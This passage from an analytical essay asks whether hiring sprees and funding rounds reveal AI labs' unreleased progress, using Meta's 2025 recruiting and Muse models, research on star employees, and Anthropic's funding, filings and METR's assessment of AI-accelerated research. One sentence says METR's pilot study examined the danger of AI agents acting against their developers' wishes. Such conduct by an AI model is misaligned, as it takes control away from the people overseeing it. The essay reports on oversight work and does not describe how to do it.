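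Nvidia would supply about half of the $5 billion round, or roughly $2.5 billion. Wang estimated that such companies typically spend 80% of the money they raise on computing power. At that rate, Thinking Machines would spend $4 billion. Some of that would go to data centre operators and to Google, with which the company reportedly has a large cloud contract, but Nvidia could still expect to get much of its investment back in sales. Nvidia could also judge the lab from Inkling, like everyone else, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence of hidden results than it would be at a lab that had published nothing.

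Reports from early November suggest that the round was still open. *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated DoNews brief, says the company announced on 5 November that it was seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation and released its Inkling 2 Small model the same day. In *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, Стаценко also writes that the company was preparing to raise the money, and reports that a third of the team had left, some for Meta.

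The Next Web had put the headcount at around 200 in July, about four times the 2025 figure. That is consistent with the reported departures if the company was hiring faster than it was losing people. An outsider who saw only one of these reports would think the lab was either collapsing or thriving. Neither number shows whether the people who left had worked on anything important.

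## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025 and the models that followed

Meta, which hired Tulloch away from Thinking Machines, had been bidding aggressively for AI researchers since the summer of 2025. It could pay them out of its profits from Facebook and Instagram, so its hiring can be assessed without accounting for a funding round. It also released models before and after the campaign, which outsiders can use to check what the hiring indicated about its progress.

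### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In a launch statement that Willison reproduced, Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. He also reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned to please human voters, not to the model people could download. LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below GPT-4o and other older rivals. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes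 a post that put it in 32nd place.

VentureBeat also reported on an anonymous, unverified post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, claiming that the model had done badly in internal tests. Meta blamed bugs for the mixed reception. In *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Weiss (2026) recalls that Meta denied accusations about how it had handled the tests.

Al-Dahle had previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, while it was still in training. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes Meta's next model, a year later, as its first release since Llama 4, so Behemoth had not come out by then. When Meta was hiring in mid-2025, there was already good public evidence that it was behind.

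### What Meta paid

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then moved to Meta, as APH Networks' *Meta Unveils New AI Model Developed by Costly, New Superintelligence Labs* recounts. At the end of the month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang.

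The $14.3 billion is much more certain than the figures for individual pay because it was the price of a deal between two companies. It also bought Meta a stake in Scale, so it doesn't measure what Wang alone was worth to Meta.

The most famous figure for Meta's offers came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few very senior people had received offers on that scale, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, denied that they had received $100 million to sign. Altman had an obvious reason to make Meta's recruits look greedy and the people who stayed look loyal, and Meta had reason to play its offers down.

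Reporters got other figures from anonymous sources. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's AI models, joined in July 2025 for what Fortune (2025) described as tens of millions of dollars a year. Bloomberg later reported more than $200 million over several years, according to The American Bazaar. The two figures are compatible, since $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year.

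The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Tulloch up to $1.5 billion, which he refused. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) explains that this total assumed the highest bonuses and very strong gains in Meta's shares. Meta disputed the report at the time. Tulloch joined a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed, so outsiders don't know whether he got more or less than the original offer.

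Meta may also end up paying much less than it offered, since people who leave early usually give up their unvested shares.

### Who came, and who left

In his memo announcing the new division, Zuckerberg named eleven researchers he had recruited besides Wang and the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. Seven of the eleven came from OpenAI. The table lists some of the best-known arrivals, including several from the following year.

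| Person | Came from | Joined Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Scale AI (chief executive) | June 2025 |
| Nat Friedman | Investing; formerly GitHub (chief executive) | Summer 2025 |
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence (chief executive) | Summer 2025 |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI (co-creator of ChatGPT) | Summer 2025 |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple (head of AI models team) | July 2025 |
| Yuanzhi Li | OpenAI | July 2025 |
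| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab (co-founder) | October 2025 |
| Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan | OpenAI (data centres and computing) | Reported April 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | August 2026 |

WIRED reported in August 2025 that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Pang went to OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months in charge of AI infrastructure at the new labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

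Less than two months after Pang left, Meta released easily the best model it had ever made. His exit had looked like a bad sign because he knew how that model was coming along and was presumably giving up most of a very large pay package. He may have left because of what OpenAI offered him, as it had been pursuing him for months.

Tulloch's exit in September 2026 is easier to interpret. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new assistant, Muse. The timing of the announcement is therefore weak evidence about Meta's research.

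### Predictions from the summer of 2025

Altman, the most prominent sceptic, said in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, and that recruiting with guaranteed pay wouldn't build a good culture. After several well-known researchers left, he told staff in a memo published by WIRED that Meta had failed to get its first choices and had gone a long way down its list. He expected "very deep cultural problems" there.

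Zuckerberg was more optimistic. He wrote in his June memo that the new group would start research on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

Both men had an interest in being believed. OpenAI's actions may be more informative than Altman's words. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that he felt as if someone had broken into their home, and that the company was adjusting its pay in response. Companies don't usually raise pay to keep people they can easily do without. But this only shows that OpenAI valued the researchers. Meta could have hired excellent people and still taken years to build anything with them.

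Zuckerberg's prediction is the easier one to check, because it has a date.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. *Life After Llama* calls it the first product of a nine-month-old lab. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta kept it small to check its new design and training methods before scaling them up. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, and only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher.

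Some of that jump was easy to get because Muse Spark was a reasoning model, unlike Llama 4 Maverick, and every leading lab had learned to build reasoning models by then. Muse Spark was also weaker at coding and at agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by itself.

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6% that day. Other news may have contributed, but if the model caused much of the rise, investors hadn't known how good the recruits' work was, even after reading about them for ten months.

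The first big update, Muse Spark 1.1, came in July, a year after Zuckerberg's memo. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave it 51 on the company's revised index, compared with 43 for the original Muse Spark and 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. The original had scored slightly above 51 before the revision.

Part of the eight-point gain came from Muse Spark 1.1 declining more often to answer factual questions it was unsure of. This lowered its hallucination rate from 73% to 38%, while its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. If the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June still applied, this change accounts for about one of the eight points. The rest reflects better performance, mostly in coding, science and knowledge work.

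Assessments differed on whether Meta had reached the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted Meta among six labs with a model scoring above 50. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described Meta as playing catch-up and reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had opened a large gap over everyone else's. If Mollick was right, Zuckerberg had missed his target by July.

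By September he had a better case. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) was subtitled "Meta reaches the frontier" and gave the new model a score of 62, four points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The version on general sale scored 61 and cost $0.55 per task, against $0.95 for an OpenAI model with the same score. So Meta took almost fifteen months from the start of the campaign to produce a model close to the best.

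The gap then widened again. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page with scores from late November, gives the ordinary version 44. The page doesn't list Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offered only to subscribers to its coding tool. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), and the same site's *Comparison of Models* ranks it first.

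The rows of the next table use different versions of the index, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The third row uses an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code, and the last row combines the tester's November pages on Meta and on Claude Fable 5.2.

| Scores from | Meta's best tested model | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
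| Early September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3: 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | 4 |
| A later revision (version 4.3) | Muse Spark 1.3: 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | 5 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder: 44 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 21 |

Muse Wonder scores seven points higher than Meta's older model, which Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* puts at 37 on the November version of the index. Meta made that gain in about six weeks. Its gap with Anthropic still grew because Anthropic also released a better model and because the tests changed, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

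According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the office work test, a model must produce finished documents from the files of a simulated business project. In one coding test, it changes real open-source software and scores zero if the change fails any essential check. On factual questions, a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know."

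Most of what the index tests is long, unsupervised work, which was Muse Spark's weak point from the start. The index leaves out speech, most visual reasoning and languages other than English, all of which matter to Meta because it wants to build an assistant for billions of people. In April, Muse Spark was the second-best model that Artificial Analysis had tested at interpreting images. A lower overall score can therefore partly reflect different priorities. But Meta presents Muse Wonder as a leader on agentic tasks, so it has little reason to object to being tested on them.

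Several recruits did leave, as Altman might have expected given his prediction. But the lab released five increasingly capable models between April and October, which would be unlikely if its culture were too damaged for it to work. Altman could fairly reply that Meta was still well behind in November despite all the money it had spent.

### Do stars keep their performance when they move?

The best-known research on this question is about Wall Street. Boris Groysberg, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. They were convenient to study because the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks clients every year to name the best analysts in each industry, which gives a public measure of an analyst's performance before and after changing employers.

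In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 ranked analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Among those who changed banks, 46% did poorly the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The hiring bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74% on news of the appointment, so investors seem to have thought it was overpaying.

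*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that analysts' performance suffered most when they moved to a bank with weaker research capabilities or moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally good banks performed worse for about two years, while those who moved to a better bank had no significant decline.

The likely explanation is that part of a star's performance belongs to the employer. An analyst relies on colleagues who cover related industries, on a sales force that brings the research to clients, and on knowing whom to ask for what. Someone who moves with a team takes some of this along. (The rankings may exaggerate the effect, since clients vote, and an analyst at a bank with a smaller sales force may do equally good work that fewer of them see.)

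It isn't obvious which kind of move Meta's recruits made. Compared with OpenAI, Meta had weaker models in 2025 and presumably less experience of what makes a model good, but it had enormous computing power. Most of the recruits signed separately, but seven of the first eleven came from OpenAI, so many already knew one another's methods, which is closer to moving as a team. Tulloch had also spent 11 years at Meta before he left in 2023, so he knew the company better than most new arrivals.

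AI researchers may also carry their methods with them more easily than analysts do. A researcher who changes employers still remembers which experiments failed, as the people Microsoft hired from Inflection presumably did, while an analyst has to leave the sales force behind.

Some evidence for this comes from medicine. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2011) tracked citations to work that 9,483 elite life scientists had published before they changed institutions. After a scientist moved, researchers at the new location cited that earlier work markedly more often. Researchers at the old location cited it almost as often as before in their papers, but less often in their patents. So ideas travel with people even when the ideas are already published, and the effect ought to be greater for unpublished methods. The study did not measure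 whether the scientists went on producing more, which was Groysberg's question.

Meta's record fits the idea that researchers bring their methods with them when they change labs. Meta had struggled with Llama 4, but within ten months of starting to hire, it had one of the five best models. That would be remarkably fast if the recruits had needed two years to recover from the move.

It's weak support, because several other things changed at once. Meta trained Muse Wonder at a new data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power, and credits the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger, stronger base models. Staff hired before the campaign also worked on the models. Other labs improved just as quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, six points above Meta, so hiring rivals' researchers at Meta's prices was evidently not the only way to catch up. Meta is also a single case,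 whereas Groysberg could compare hundreds of moves.

### What the hiring could show at the time

An outsider in the summer of 2025 could have learned from the campaign that Zuckerberg cared enough about AI to spend billions on it, and could have guessed from his hires some of what he wanted to build. Several of the researchers from OpenAI had worked on its reasoning models, and Meta's next model was a reasoning model. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that the three who joined in April 2026 had helped plan OpenAI's data centres, which suggests that Meta intended to build many more of its own.

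The campaign was also a fair reason to expect better models from Meta a year or so later, but not to think that Meta already had one. It was probably mild evidence that it didn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of giant technology companies with an excellent unreleased model would go on a similar hiring spree to extend their lead, and that 60% of those without such a model would do so to catch up. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.5, which would cut a 20% estimate that Meta had such a model to about 11%.

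The ratio is below 1 only because Meta could afford the researchers either way. A small lab with little money might struggle to recruit a star researcher without something impressive to show, so its ratio could be above 1.

Researchers' reasons for joining the same company can also change over time. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined Meta in August 2026. By then Meta had released three competitive models and was about to release a fourth, so he could have joined partly for its research. That motive would have been much less likely in the months after Llama 4. Outsiders can't tell how much the research mattered to him without knowing what Meta paid him.

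## Anthropic: funding rounds compared with what insiders and inspectors saw

Anthropic looks like the strongest case for reading hires and funding as signs of progress, though most of its results came years after the first researchers and funding arrived. Well-known researchers left OpenAI together to start the company, and investors gave them hundreds of millions of dollars before they had a product. They went on to build some of the best models in the world, and in November 2026 Anthropic's best model scored well above Meta's.

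### Leaving OpenAI

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a project with a handful of colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year. The group included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more data and computing power.

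Amodei has since said the founders believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger would not be enough to make them safe. He has denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

The first belief came from the founders' own research, and they left senior jobs to act on it, which was a credible signal that they meant it. But OpenAI had published the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 results in May, so an outsider who read both papers had much of the same evidence. Anthropic was too new to have results of its own.

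The departure could also have misled people about OpenAI. Losing the researchers behind GPT-3 might have looked like a sign of trouble, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later.

### The FTX round

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI safety, led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from his companies.

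Bankman-Fried was a trader, not an AI researcher, and there is no public sign that his staff tested Anthropic's technology in any depth. They could have learned a fair amount from its papers, which reported real results and were available to anyone. In December 2021 Anthropic described experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters, and in the month of the FTX round it published work on using human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

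Bankman-Fried also had a motive that had little to do with results. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a serious danger to humanity. Someone who wants a safety-minded lab to exist may fund it whether or not it has discovered anything, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, much as a chip maker's wish for customers does.

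In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking FTX customers' deposits, some of which he had spent on investments. Much of the risk therefore fell on customers who didn't know they were taking it, which makes the round even weaker evidence of Anthropic's internal progress. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion, at a large profit, but that doesn't mean he knew of a hidden result when he invested.

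### When the models existed

| Date | Funding | Inside Anthropic | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | A new team | The founders' plans |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Research models | Papers about some of them |
| Summer 2022 | – | First version of Claude finished | Nothing about Claude |
| Late 2022 | About $300 million from Google | Claude in testing | Nothing about the investment until February 2023 |
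| March 2023 | – | – | Release of Claude |
| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation | Claude Mythos in development | Earlier Claude models |
| 24 February 2026 | – | Staff start using an early Mythos | Nothing about Mythos |
| 26 March 2026 | – | – | Leaked drafts describing Mythos |
| 7 April 2026 | – | – | Announcement and limited release of Mythos Preview |

Anthropic delayed releasing the first Claude to do more safety testing and to avoid starting a race between labs. For at least six months it had a working chatbot that the public couldn't use, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. Outsiders hope to detect this kind of internal progress, but the FTX round couldn't have revealed it because the round closed before the model was finished.

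Google's investment is more likely to have reflected Anthropic's internal progress. Claude existed by then, and Google had its own language models to compare it with. But Google was also gaining a cloud customer, ChatGPT had just made every chatbot developer more attractive to investors, and it isn't clear what Google saw. Outsiders couldn't have used the signal at the time, because the investment became public only weeks before Claude did.

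### The round before Mythos

Mythos was good enough at finding flaws in software that Anthropic initially limited it to selected organisations. The company had announced its $30 billion round less than two months earlier. Investors may have expected a model this capable, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

Revenue alone explains the price well enough. When Anthropic raised money at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, its annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion. By February 2026, revenue had nearly tripled to $14 billion while the valuation had roughly doubled, so investors were paying about 27 times annualised revenue, down from about 37. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. An investor who expected another year of that growth was paying less than three times the revenue they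 expected a year later.

The dates also make it less likely that investors secretly saw Mythos. Excluding the new money, the valuation was $350 billion, a figure the press had reported in early January, about seven weeks before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model. Some investors may have heard encouraging things about the training run, but nothing in the public record suggests that they tried the model, and the valuation can be explained without assuming they did.

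Anthropic did have a much better model on the way at the time of the February round, so anyone who took the round as a sign of one would still have been right. That guess would have been fairly safe without the round, because a leading lab nearly always has a better model in development than the one it sells. The first specific public evidence about Mythos came from the leak in March.

By then, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, was already inspecting AI use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The study ran from 16 February to 16 March, which included the first three weeks of Mythos's internal use. It examined the danger of agents acting against their developers' wishes, not how fast research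 was going.

### What the share-sale filings disclosed

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. To list in the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, and it can be liable to investors for misleading statements in it. That makes the S-1 more credible than a press release.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. It had also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at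 the third-quarter rate. A company that signs such contracts must expect enormous growth, but it doesn't need to have already made a breakthrough.

The amount Anthropic had raised was also very different from the amount it had spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. An outsider who used the total raised to estimate how much research Anthropic had already paid for would have been badly wrong.

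Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. On 2 November it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic stated in the S-1 that week that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

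Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

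### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already discussed the same question. It covers models the company had not released, including one it calls Model 2, so readers at least learned that the model existed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic had chosen to disclose, assuming it hadn't left out the worst.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports two of the disclosures. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, and AI was making internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

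METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

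In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

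Anthropic had published nothing plainly false, and its private estimate was below two. But a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a figure well below two, and only someone with both versions could see how close to two the estimate was.

METR (2026) had already criticised the equivalent section of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample in a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An investor is unlikely to find an error like that or to care much about it.

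### METR's eleven weeks inside

METR's staff worked on the larger assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment (though Anthropic let them use its models for free), interviewed about fifteen employees, and put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. That comes to roughly 1,100 hours, more than nine times the 118 hours of due diligence that venture capitalists reported for an average deal.

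METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare models over time. METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's staff could use it, so it could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

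After that date they rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

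After weighing this with evidence it couldn't publish, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that a computer can grade. How far the gains extend to messier work is uncertain.

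The unreleased models significantly changed this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models since then make that much harder to believe. A funding round could not have shown whether progress had jumped once or accelerated lastingly, because either would raise Anthropic's valuation.

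METR also had data on computing power, which let it rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would still have been 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution.

Similar numbers can measure different things. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run, and it may fail.

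Cotra argues that the 12 and the 2 could both be about right. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' work, so doubling progress takes much more than a doubling of that work. Using a simple model, she estimates that the work would have to speed up four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have run out.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's sales growth slowed and its operating profit became a loss, while METR's data indicate that research was going faster than ever. A valuation would have combined these two trends, but an inspector can examine the financial and research records separately.

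METR's finding is also more convincing because, as Mowshowitz notes, METR's team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up its research, and its claim was closer to the truth than the sceptics' estimates. Outsiders still had reason to discount the claim, since a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress.

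### What METR's readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it redacted heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. McCandlish, now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

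The explanation is reasonable because competitors could use such details, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation. METR's protections against that were control over its own conclusions and the freedom to disclose where a redaction mattered. It listed the missing items in a table, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

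The dispute over the 80% figure is a good example. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out *training* compute, which is a different thing. In the model Tadepalli uses, the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

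Doubling the rate takes about a 3.5-fold increase in labour if only labour grows, but just a doubling of labour if R&D compute doubles too. Taking this extra compute into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR may be able to answer the objection with data it has seen, but its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

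METR's access was also limited. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try those models, so it relied on the company's benchmark scores. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

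Like an investor, an inspector can have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. An investor who is wrong about a lab loses money, while METR mainly risks its reputation. Because most of the evidence is redacted, a mistake by METR could go undiscovered for years.

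### Choosing a case because it succeeded

Working out a likelihood ratio for the exodus of 2020 and the funding rounds that followed requires looking at labs that didn't succeed as well as at Anthropic. Without that comparison, it is easy to conclude in hindsight that these events were early signs of Anthropic's results in 2026.

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also had well-known founders and large rounds, but none carried out its original plan. In early 2023, an outsider who knew only the founders' careers and the sums raised would have struggled to pick Anthropic from the four. The four are also a biased sample, because all of them are famous enough to have been written about, and labs that raised money and quietly disappeared are harder to find.

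Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic is weak evidence that he could recognise a great AI lab before it had a product. Around the time FTX collapsed, its sister firm, Alameda Research, listed nearly 500 private investments worth more than $5 billion in total. With that many bets, an investor has a decent chance of owning at least one spectacular winner without any special insight.

Inspections also have a selection problem. Anthropic invited METR in, and a lab whose research had stalled would have been less likely to do so, particularly just before selling shares. METR's access made its estimate for Anthropic much better than any outsiders could have made from a valuation. But nobody has published a comparable assessment of a lab that raised billions and released nothing, so we can't yet know how often an inspector would find that funding had accurately reflected a lab's progress.
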